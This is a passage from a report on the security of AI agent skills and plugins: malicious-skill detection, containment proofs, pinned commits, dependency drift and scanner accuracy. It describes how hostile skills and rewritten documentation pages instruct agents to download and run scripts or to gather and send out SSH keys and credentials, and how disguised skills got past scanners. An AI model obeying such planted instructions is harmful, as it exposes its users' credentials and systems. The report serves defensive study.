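However, the researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published attack methods. The detector caught 28 of the 44 real ones, and its F1 score on the real malware and the harmless skills from the same collection was 0.68. It still did clearly better than the same language model without the list of mismatches, which caught 14.

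One of the real samples shows why the fixed rule helps. A skill for editing presentations contained a hidden instruction that gave a remote attacker control of the computer. The language model classified the skill as safe because it treated running generated code as a normal part of editing presentations. But the code analyser had found that the skill decoded and ran hidden text, which the manifest didn't declare, so the rule overrode the model's classification.

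The detector would produce many false warnings if it were run on a whole registry. If 1% of the 49,943 OpenClaw skills were malicious, and the detector caught the same share of them as it did of the real samples, it would find about 318 of 499. At its measured false-positive rate of 2.2%, it would also flag about 1,080 benign skills, so roughly three in four warnings would be wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore describe flagged skills as candidates for review.

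### Why no analyser can decide every case

Better engineering could fix some of these errors, but no analyser can be right about every program. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program would ever read the password file. Someone could then take any program *P* that doesn't touch that file and write a new program that runs *P* and then reads the file. The new program reads the file only if *P* finishes, so the analyser would also reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for all programs, so the analyser can't exist. The same argument works for sending data, deleting files or any similar behaviour.

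Every analyser must miss some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones, or sometimes give no answer. A sandbox avoids this problem because it checks each operation only when the program attempts it.

An analyser can still give a guarantee if it errs in only one direction. Let *E* be the set of things a script can really do, and let *Ê* be the analyser's estimate. If the analyser includes everything it can't rule out, *Ê* contains all of *E*. When *Ê* is also within the declared set *D*, it follows that

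*E* ⊆ *Ê* ⊆ *D*,

and the script can't exceed its declaration. If *Ê* isn't within *D*, the script may or may not be harmless, and the analyser rejects it either way.

Suppose invoice-export's script names each PDF after the client in the invoice. If nothing restricts the name, a crafted invoice could direct the file to another folder, so the analyser has to report that the script may write anywhere. The author can fix this by adding a check on the name. The rejection is useful here because it reveals the same kind of flaw that version 1.0 had.

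### Proofs of containment

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, lets the recipient of a program verify that it is safe without trusting its author. The author sends a proof of safety with the program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is usually quick.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this idea to the formal level. The paper appeared eight days after the one that called the level aspirational. Its central theorem concerns capability containment, which means that every capability used in a session is one that the manifest declares. The theorem requires three kinds of evidence:

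- An analyser has estimated the effects of every script in the way described above, and the estimates fall within the declared set.
- The gate's code has passed an automatic check that it can't forward a tool call outside the declared set, whatever the language model requests.
- A search through all possible sessions up to a certain length has found none in which the log and the actual changes disagree.

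Scripts and tool calls need separate treatment because a script's text determines its behaviour, while nobody can list in advance which calls a language model will make. Metere does not analyse the model and assumes it could make any call.

When the runtime starts, it repeats all three checks instead of relying on the author's copy of the evidence. If the results differ, it lowers the skill to "declared".

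Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. Its manifest declared access to one group of websites and permission to read a cache folder. The analysis showed that the script also wrote to the cache, so the user had to either extend the manifest or change the script. The method assumes that any program a script starts can do anything, unless the analyser has examined that program too. The compiled PDF binary would therefore keep invoice-export from reaching the formal level.

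The theorem holds only if the analyser includes everything it can't rule out, every tool call passes through the gate, and the runtime has no relevant bugs. Even then, the proof shows only that undeclared actions never reach the system, which is slightly narrower than the theorem as stated. The formal definition of containment also counts requests that the gate refused, and a language model can always make an undeclared request.

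The published program does less than the theorem requires. The theorem needs an analyser that misses nothing, but the program looks for known patterns in a script's text and can miss an operation that matches none of them. The program also searches sessions by listing every possible sequence of tool calls. With four declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 5ⁿ sequences of *n* calls. A computer can easily check the 390,625 sequences of eight calls, but Metere puts the typical length needed at about 100 calls, which gives about 8 × 10⁶⁹ sequences. The paper describes a logical solver that could handle such lengths without listing every sequence, but the published program does not use it. For now, a "formal" label from this program is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests.

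Bhardwaj proves a similar theorem for a tool called SkillFortify, which divides access into eight types of resource, such as files, network and shell, and four levels (none, read, write and admin). If the level SkillFortify infers for each resource is no higher than the level declared, no run of the skill exceeds its declaration. The theorem covers only operations that SkillFortify extracts from the skill's text, so it doesn't cover a command that a script assembles at run time.

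The theorem is also only as precise as the terms used to declare access. Invoice-export needs write access to files, which in this system includes read access, so a version that read saved passwords would still be within its declaration. So would a version that sent them to another host, because the declared network access doesn't name a host. SkillFortify's separate search for suspicious patterns might catch such a version, but the theorem wouldn't rule it out.

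Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Pattern matching alone made all 250 detections. An analysis of how data moves through a skill found nothing further, which Bhardwaj reports as a negative result. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of the proofs, because the theorem contributes a guarantee about the skills that pass, which a count of detections can't measure.

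Bhardwaj also states a theorem about confining a skill while it runs, but the theorem describes what a correct sandbox would have to do, and SkillFortify doesn't include a sandbox.

### When the manifest asks for too much

Containment limits a skill to what its manifest declares, so a broad manifest makes containment easy to prove. If invoice-export's author declared access to every file and every host, a version that stole passwords would satisfy both theorems. Metere accepts this, but argues that the people who approve the skill can at least see excessive requests.

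Behavioral Integrity Verification helps only with permissions that the code doesn't use. If the manifest requests password access and the script never reads a password, the comparison reports an unused permission. If the script does read passwords, the manifest matches the code and the comparison reports nothing, even if the script steals them.

Proof-carrying code avoided this problem because the recipient set the rules and the author had to prove that the program obeyed them. With the proofs for agent skills, the author sets the rules. A company could restore the original arrangement by requiring *Ê* ⊆ *U*, where *Ê* is the analyser's estimate and *U* is the access the company's own policy permits. A dishonest manifest then wouldn't matter. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify partly does this, since its installer rejects any version of a skill whose required capabilities exceed a list that the company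 allows.

A company that verifies a skill's behaviour before trusting it has to decide what access the skill should need. This is easy for a skill that exports invoices, which plainly doesn't need saved passwords. It is much harder for a skill that manages cloud servers, because it legitimately needs to read credentials and send them over the network.

### Observing a package in a test environment

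A company can run code somewhere safe and record what it does, instead of predicting what it will do. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues built a system that does this for Python libraries (*Preflight*, 2026). They didn't test agent skills, but many skills contain Python scripts that install such libraries.

Preflight tests a library as one program uses it. It first finds which of the library's functions the program refers to. A language model then writes a short test script that calls those functions, and a fixed set of rules checks the script before it runs. Calling the functions matters because malicious code may run only when a program calls a certain function. In two real cases, test scripts that called the relevant functions exposed the malware, while scripts that only loaded the library did not.

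The test runs in a restricted container. Preflight records:

- the network addresses that the library tries to contact
- sensitive environment variables that it reads
- lasting changes to files
- other programs that it starts
- the types of system call that it makes.

Harmless libraries do many of these things too, so Preflight looks mainly for changes between versions. It compares the behaviour it records for a new version and an older one, and picks out what appears only in the new version. It rates the new version "malicious" if there are two or more critical findings, "suspicious" if there is one, and "clean" if there are none. A serious finding from a separate scan of the source code can override this verdict, though it didn't in the cases below.

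Jandali and colleagues tested releases from four real supply-chain attacks. They tested LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in two different programs.

| Library and use | Versions | Critical findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, ordinary client | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | 0 | Clean |
| LiteLLM, proxy server | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | 14 | Malicious |
| Ultralytics, image recognition | 8.3.40 and 8.3.41 | 6 | Malicious |
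| ctx | 0.1.2 and 0.2.2 | 3 | Malicious |
| DurableTask | Affected release only | 3 | Malicious |

The DurableTask verdict is weaker than it appears because the researchers had no suitable earlier version for comparison, and two of the three findings were addresses belonging to the test environment. Without those two, the verdict under Preflight's rule would have been "suspicious".

Preflight also gave a clean verdict to all 100 harmless libraries in the test. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%.

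The clean verdict for the LiteLLM client is correct in a narrow sense, because that program never reaches the malicious code. Preflight ties its signed certificate to the exact program and library versions, so a company has to repeat the test if either changes. This works well for invoice-export's script, which calls the same functions on every run, but much less well for code an agent writes itself. Once a compromised library is on the machine, the model may write a command that calls a function nobody tested.

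A comparison between versions also depends on the older one being harmless. If invoice-export had read saved passwords from its first release, that behaviour would be in both records and the comparison would leave it out. Preflight might not record the reading at all, since it lists changes to files but not which files a program read. And a test covers only the inputs it uses, so code that acts only on a certain date or a certain client's invoice may do nothing suspicious until it reaches a real user.

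## Whether the approved code is the code that runs

A review or trial run covers the code somebody examined, but an agent may run different code a week later. Suppose a company approves invoice-export on 1 March. What runs on a later day consists of the package's own files, the dependencies that the installer fetched, and any remote content that the agent reads as it works. The company approved all three as they stood on 1 March. Comparing hashes of the skill folder can show that the package's files haven't changed, but it doesn't check the dependencies or the remote content. In four widely used agent runtimes, even the check on the package's files was incomplete.

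### The pinned commit

Some plugin registries pin each plugin to a reviewed commit in its author's git repository. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, identifies a commit by a hash that covers every file in it, so the same hash should always give the same files. To install the plugin, the runtime uses git to fetch that commit and check it out, which means writing its files to disk.

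In September 2026 the security company AIR published a flaw in this step and named it Plugin4Shell. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git accepts names as well as hashes, and some hosting services allow a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks like a hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a branch to deliver different code without changing the pin. Gemini CLI fetched commits differently but lacked the same check.

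To fix this, the runtime should compare the hash of the commit that git checked out with the pinned hash, and load the plugin only if they match. Developers could easily overlook this check, because a non-malicious repository always delivers the right commit and ordinary tests pass without it. Git's usual hash function, SHA-1, is weaker than SHA-256, and researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017. But git now detects files made with the known technique, and nobody has published a way to match the hash of an existing commit.

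Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the checkout. When a registry approved a new version of a plugin and moved the pin, every runtime with that plugin would fetch it again. A hostile repository owner could then substitute other code, and people who had installed a reviewed plugin months earlier would receive the substituted code without doing anything.

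AIR found the problem in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI and doesn't plan to repair it, so existing installations will keep the flaw. Google tells users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent that doesn't use this pinning system. Switching removes the flaw, but a company that wants to hold its plugins at reviewed versions will need another way to do so.

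According to IlSoftware.it, GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags whose names imitate commit hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Bitbucket allows such names, and so do servers that companies run themselves.

Both are right, and GitHub's point probably covers most packages. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills for *Context Matters* and found that GitHub was the main host for most of them. If plugins follow the same pattern, GitHub's naming rule already protected most users of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. But their safety then depended on GitHub keeping the rule and enforcing it without bugs, even though the runtime could have checked the hash itself.

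AIR built working exploits against all four runtimes, but Help Net Security doesn't report any attacks that used the flaw. AIR argues that no registry can guarantee protection, because the check has to run on the user's machine. It also says customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected. A registry could protect its customers by refusing plugins from hosts that allow misleading names, but they would still rely on the registry to keep doing so.

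### Dependencies of a pinned package

Checking the commit ensures that the package's own files are the approved ones. Most packages also need libraries, and those libraries need others. Suppose invoice-export's author pins its spreadsheet library to version 2.1. If that library accepts any recent version of a ZIP library, the installer will normally choose the newest one available at the time. Two users who install the same version of invoice-export on different days can then get different code.

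Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that Corelight, a network-security company, found that one MCP server on an administrator's workstation in its own lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Nobody had changed the server's configuration, and its version number stayed the same throughout. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

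The workstation started its servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. Each configuration entry named an exact release or commit. For one community server, its developers had published a lockfile listing the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx did not use it. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of roughly 60 dependencies afresh from PyPI.

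Dependencies can drift this quickly even if each library rarely changes. If 60 libraries each have three releases a year, there are 180 releases a year, or about one every two days.

Corelight reported changing dependencies, not an attack, but the frequent rebuilds matter because a hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours. The assistant on Corelight's workstation started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a saved environment, but the launcher had built a new one about every two days. If an attacker controls a dependency for two hours, the chance that a machine on this schedule rebuilds during that time is about 2/48, or 4%. If a company has 50 such machines and they rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs the hijacked release is

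1 − (1 − 2/48)⁵⁰ ≈ 88%.

That machine would keep using the hijacked release until its next rebuild, even after PyPI removed it. The servers on Corelight's workstation also had a lot of access, making more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, about two-thirds, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. Some of the 23 fetch dependencies only when someone installs them or builds an image, so they don't all necessarily change from one launch to the next. James Lagermann, who ran the study, says every administrator he has spoken to was using at least one such server, but he doesn't say how many he spoke to.

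To test a remedy, Corelight pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly. Over two weeks the assistants started the servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the first day's list every time.

When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security. The server's developers had tested the lockfile's versions together at some point but hadn't kept the lockfile current.

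### Pages that change after review

A complete lockfile fixes *P* and *D*, but a package can still direct the agent to a web page whose owner can rewrite it. Before publishing Plugin4Shell, AIR demonstrated this in an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill's stated purpose was to design a web page using Google's Stitch tool. It contained no setup instructions and sent the agent to documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

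At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script sent AIR only the user's email address.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the skill's file and its GitHub history and found no malicious line. The skill told the agent to consult the current documentation and install whatever was missing, which is normal advice for new software, and only the address it gave was wrong. AIR never needed to change the file, so a hash comparison would have passed both before and after the page at that address changed.

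AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. Hoppe's check supports the method but not the figure. Help Net Security writes that someone later pulled the skill, but Hoppe found its file still available in a popular public collection on 23 September 2026.

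The most reliable defence is to keep instructions inside the package. A Stitch skill's author could copy the documentation into the skill folder, so that any change to the copy would change the folder's hash. The author would then have to release updates as the copy went out of date. A network allowlist is a weaker defence here because the skill openly named the documentation site, and a company that approved the skill would probably have allowed the site too. A sandbox could still have limited what the downloaded script could access.

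Remote MCP servers are harder to pin to an approved version. Red Hat notes that a server's operator can change what the server returns without a commit or a review. A runtime can store a hash of the server's tool descriptions and ask the user to approve them again if they change. Hashing doesn't work for the server's replies, which are meant to change. A company that approves a remote server is therefore trusting the operator's future behaviour, and can only limit what the agent sends to the server and what it may do with the replies.

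### New owners

Even if nobody edits a package or a web page, control of its address can pass to someone else. Two large registries, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly link to skills in GitHub repositories instead of storing copies. When a developer changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. But the old username can become available, and whoever registers it may be able to take over addresses that the registries still list. GitHub prevents this for repositories with enough downloads by retiring their names.

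The missing check was on identity. The registries recorded where a skill was, but didn't confirm that the same person still controlled it.

Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. They registered the old usernames without disturbing the forwarding, and kept them so that nobody else could use them. They had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars and may have missed others. The affected skills weren't very popular. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

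AIR reports much larger figures. It says that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. Help Net Security repeats the figures without independently confirming them, and doesn't make clear whether criminals took over the skills or AIR did so as a demonstration. Holzbauer and colleagues instead counted skills that someone could have taken over, and didn't report that anyone had.

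They advise registries to store and distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does, so that a new owner of the old address can't change what users download. A pinned hash also works if the runtime checks it.

A signature is reliable only if the verifier identifies the signer by something that a new owner of the signer's name can't acquire. If a company trusts a GitHub workflow by its repository's name, someone who takes over that name could produce signatures that pass verification. A verifier should check the permanent number that Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows also record for the repository's owner, because it doesn't transfer to a new account with the same name.

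Web addresses have the same problem. *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else*, from the security company Zenity, reports public skills that run code from servers that no longer exist. If a server's domain name has lapsed, whoever registers it next could supply the code.

### Publishers who wait

In the campaign that Zenity uncovered in summer 2026, the attackers copied real skills and published the copies on skills.sh under similar names, without having to take over anything. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the copies were harmless while they gained installs. The attackers later added instructions for agents to find SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them out.

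Pinning to a commit would have protected people who installed the skill before the change, since they would have kept the harmless version, but anyone who first installed it afterward would have pinned the malicious version.

The best-known figure from this campaign is 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* explains that this figure is the sum of the public install counters for a family of skills, some of which showed nearly 300,000 each. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, counts installs rather than unique users, so someone who installed six of the skills would count six times. An automated pipeline that reinstalls a skill 100 times a day would add 36,500 installs a year if the counter records every one. Some people will also have installed a harmless version and never updated it.

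The number of victims is therefore unknown. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity couldn't say how many people the campaign affected, so its headline has little support. Zenity has also blurred the distinction between installs and machines. Zenity (2026) announced that one malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs, but the company's product page says the skill reached 250,000 "machines". Zenity also used the findings to launch a tool that tests skills by running them. The evidence for the attack is much stronger than the evidence for its size, since Vercel and GitHub removed the skills after Zenity reported them.

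### Approving each change

A runtime can ask for approval again whenever the content changes. Cursor, a code editor, originally didn't do this for MCP server settings. It stored each approval under the server's name, so someone could alter the settings after a user had approved them, and the altered settings could run new commands every time the user opened the project. The security company Check Point found the flaw in 2025, and Canyon Road, a vendor of agent-security software, lists it as CVE-2025-54136. Cursor's developers fixed it by requiring fresh approval for any change to the settings.

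The table shows which remedy works for each kind of change.

| What changed | Remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime received a different commit from the pinned one | Compare the hash of the checked-out commit with the pin, at installation and at every update | Files that someone alters on disk afterwards, unless the runtime also hashes them at loading |
| The package's dependencies moved to new versions | A lockfile with the hash of every dependency, and a launcher that uses it | Code that the package downloads by other means |
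| A web page that the agent follows | Keep instructions inside the package | Replies from remote MCP servers, and pages the agent has to read for its task |
| The address passed to a new owner | A checked hash for existing users, and registries that store the files for new ones | An attacker who takes over the publisher's account at the registry |
| The publisher released a malicious update | Fresh approval of the changed content | A reviewer who doesn't recognise the harmful change |

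Only the first two remedies work automatically. Fresh approval needs a person or a tool to judge each change. Corelight's one server changed its dependencies about three times a week, so a company with 20 similar servers would have about 60 new sets of dependencies to approve each week, enough to cause approval fatigue.

The company can reduce this work by grouping updates and having the runtime show only what has changed. For invoice-export, a corrected sentence in the instructions needs only a quick look, but a new host or dependency needs careful review. Red Hat advises reviewers to read the change itself rather than the author's description, because AI tools now write convincing descriptions.

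### Fixed code and security updates

All of these remedies delay updates, including those that fix security flaws. A company that freezes invoice-export at version 1.0 is safe from a hijacked version 1.1. But if 1.1 is the genuine release that fixes the file-overwriting flaw, the company keeps that flaw. Once the fix is public, attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

A common compromise is to wait a few days before accepting a release. Let *h* be the number of hijacked releases a year among a company's dependencies, and *T* the time before somebody detects one. Let *f* be the number of security fixes a year, and *q* the daily chance that an attacker exploits a given flaw after its fix is public. If the company waits *d* days, and would otherwise install every release at once, the expected number of incidents a year is roughly

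*h* · Pr(*T* > *d*) + *f* · *q* · *d*.

As the delay grows, the first term falls quickly if people usually detect hijacked releases within hours or days, and the second rises steadily. In an invented example, a company gets two hijacked releases and twelve fixes a year, and *q* = 0.1%. With no delay, it expects two incidents a year. If 5% of hijacked releases remain undetected after three days, a three-day wait reduces that to 0.10 + 0.036, or about 0.14. If 2% remain undetected after a month, a 30-day wait gives 0.04 + 0.36, or 0.40. In this example, a short wait is much better than no wait, and a long one loses some of the benefit.

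Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* describes an incident on 29 October 2026 in which Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have been affected. Anyone who waited a day before updating would have avoided the malicious versions. But waiting works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, and for skills this may take far longer. Zenity says the skill with 250,000 installs went undetected for months.

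The delay can also be shorter for security fixes than for other releases. To identify a security fix, the company can check whether an independent advisory describes the flaw, and read the change before accepting it. It shouldn't rely on the publisher's label, since an attacker with a stolen account can call a malicious release an urgent fix.

Maintainers can do much of this work for everyone who uses their package. Red Hat recommends that they publish lockfiles and use Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates when a dependency has a known flaw. The package then doesn't change between releases, and each update goes through the project's tests and review. Red Hat also suggests pointing users to a tagged release instead of the latest code. A tag is only a name for a commit, so Red Hat tells maintainers to stop anyone from moving it. Users who record the commit's hash don't have to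 rely on that protection. Lagermann says his team checks the MCP servers it maintains for known flaws every night and releases any fix the next morning with a list of changes.

Agent runtimes need faster updates than the packages they load. A company that had frozen Claude Code at a version before 2.1.179 would have kept the flaw that let plugins bypass their pins, however carefully it had pinned the plugins. But the October incident shows that updates to the tools themselves can be malicious, so the company also needs to check the publisher's signature on each new runtime, or the hash if there is no signature.

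## Whether a trusted publisher or a clean scan shows that code is harmless

If a runtime checks every hash, a company knows that its agents run the code it approved. Someone still has to decide what to approve, and few companies have time to read every script. Many will approve a package because they know its publisher or because a scanner found nothing wrong with it.

### Malware with a valid signature

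Attackers have signed malware for many years. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş found valid signatures on 189 of 325 signed samples of ordinary Windows malware. Some attackers had stolen a software company's key, and others had obtained a certificate by posing as a real company.

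In a more recent campaign called TamperedChef, the attackers obtained signing certificates through a series of their own shell companies, registered in the United States. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Acronis, says they used adverts and search results to distribute malicious programs that also did what the adverts promised, such as editing PDFs. The programs carried valid Extended Validation certificates, which a certificate authority issues only after checking that the applicant is a legally registered business. Whenever an authority revoked one certificate, the attackers replaced it with one issued to another company.

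The shell companies were really registered, so checking their registration couldn't expose them. A runtime that trusted any publisher with a valid certificate would have accepted software from each new one. A short list of trusted keys would have blocked that software, unless an employee who wanted the PDF editor had its key added.

Well-known publishers with good intentions also release unsafe code. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes a skill for controlling Roku devices whose author is a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill does its job, but it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram and a local channel without clear access control, and it doesn't properly disclose this. A signature would have correctly identified the author but would not have fixed the flaw. The ClawHub registry had no signatures when Koc and colleagues collected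 their data in May 2026, although it planned to add them.

A publisher's identity is more useful as evidence against a package than for it. If one skill from an account turns out to be malware, a registry has good reason to examine everything else that account has published, and this mattered a great deal on ClawHub.

### The ClawHub campaign

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found that 341 were malicious and linked 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. A day later, VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, published *From Automation to Infection* (2026), which traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account.

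These skills offered ordinary services, such as financial data or social media analysis, and the packages looked clean. The one that VirusTotal describes in detail contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told the user to first install a required program from an outside site. That program was a trojan on Windows and, on macOS, a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

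The antivirus engines missed the attack at first because the file they received contained instructions to run outside software, not the harmful program itself. VirusTotal found those instructions with Code Insight, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to read a skill's instructions along with its code. When VirusTotal submitted the downloaded programs, several engines recognised them as malware.

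OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on the registry. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the registry looks up each skill's SHA-256 hash in VirusTotal's database and uploads the whole skill for analysis if there is no match. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the registry automatically approves skills judged harmless, puts a warning label on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day, which may catch skills that attackers change after approval, as in the skills.sh campaign that TechRadar covered in August.

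OpenClaw told users that virus scanning "is not a silver bullet" and that malicious instructions in ordinary language wouldn't match a virus signature. By May, the registry had added a static analyser, which searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for excessive or undisclosed access. A language model then produces a final verdict from the three scanners' results and information about the package's origin.

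### Why counts of malicious skills differ

Counts of malicious skills vary widely. By Koi's count, about one ClawHub skill in eight was malicious. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two other registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. Help Net Security reports in *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) that the antivirus company ESET found over 3,000 among nearly 900,000. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) confirmed 131 among about 134,000. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 real malicious skills to test scanners.

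| Count | Skills examined | How a skill came to count as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Koi's own audit | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Suspicious behaviour in a test run, then review by two researchers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | The registry's automated verdict | 206 (0.31%) |
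| ESET, March to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | ESET's own analysis | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Etteib and colleagues, 2026 | About 134,000 from three marketplaces | Human review of 359 skills that a detector had flagged | 131 (about 0.1%) |
| Guo and colleagues | No fixed set | Public reports and searches, then review by two researchers | 703 (no rate) |

Most of the gap between Koi's result and the others comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, on one small registry, ClawHub. Without the campaign's 335 skills, Koi would have counted 6 out of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the other results. Liu and colleagues didn't examine ClawHub.

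Counts of malicious skills depend on when they were made, because registries grow quickly and remove reported malware. Koi later raised its count to 824. By the end of May, ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills, and Koc and colleagues counted only the latest versions that were still public. Between March and May, the number of malicious skills ESET had found rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3% because the number it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000.

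Liu and colleagues used one of the strictest definitions of a malicious skill. They searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and 4,287 skills matched at least one. They ran each of these in a container that held fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then read those 762 skills and kept the 157 whose code indicated intentional abuse. The team didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so 157 is a minimum.

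ClawHub's malicious verdicts also cover skills that could harm people other than the user. For example, the registry refuses to distribute a browser-automation skill that openly helps its user get past websites' defences against bots, because of what it could do to others, even though it may be safe for the person who installs it.

Figures for security flaws are much higher than those for malware because most flaws are mistakes. *Technical Report* (2026), for instance, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills. As described earlier, an even larger share of skills have undeclared capabilities, but that share is no better as an estimate of malware.

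The 703 skills in MalSkillBench don't show how common malicious skills are, because Guo and colleagues searched specifically for malware. They started from public reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from repository histories. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. Since Koi and VirusTotal examined the same registry in the same week, many skills probably appear in several counts, and adding the counts would overstate the total.

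Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of their detector's warnings were right, but the correct figure is 36% (131 of 359). Including tools for attacking other people's systems, which the researchers listed separately, would raise it only to 59% (211 of 359).

### Harmful programs outside the package

Guo and colleagues found that 607 of their 703 real samples, or 86.3%, relied on a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did. The skill claimed to need a helper program, which contained the harmful code. A scanner that inspects only the package can't examine the helper, though it can warn that the instructions ask for one.

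A malicious copy of invoice-export could work this way by leaving out the PDF binary and telling the agent to install a PDF tool from an outside site. Many honest skills give similar instructions, so a warning about the instruction alone doesn't show whether the skill is malicious. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* reports that malicious behaviour can also appear two, three or more stages after a skill that looks benign.

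To compare scanners, Guo and colleagues added 3,214 malicious skills that they had generated and confirmed in a sandbox, and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. They also collected 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub, which they treated as harmless. The table shows the results for four scanners.

| Scanner | Share caught, all 3,944 malicious skills | Share caught, 703 real ones | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
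|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal detects real malware very well but does poorly on the full set, because the real samples are so alike. It caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver a malicious program, which make up most of the real samples, but only 3 of the 33 real skills that steal credentials directly. A registry that tested it only on current malware would overestimate how well it detects other attacks.

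VirusTotal's four false alarms probably also understate how often it flags harmless skills. The 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal would have wrongly blocked were less likely to be in the set.

Scanners that used a language model caught more attacks, partly because they could compare a skill's code with its instructions, but they also flagged many harmless skills that install helpers or ask for login tokens. The scanner with the best overall score, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 937 of the harmless ones. A registry that blocked everything this scanner flagged would have refused nearly a quarter of these popular, harmless skills.

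### Scanners against disguised skills

A scanner that catches today's malware may fail once attackers design skills to evade it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cloak and Detonate*. They used a program called SkillCloak to disguise 1,613 malicious skills from a ClawHub archive that at least one scanner had already flagged. They tested eight scanners, five that used fixed rules and three that combined rules with a language model.

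One of SkillCloak's two general methods changes how suspicious content looks without changing what it does. More than 80% of the skills disguised this way got past most of the rule-based scanners, though one scanner let through only 67.7%. Cisco's scanner, one of the three combined scanners, let through 96%.

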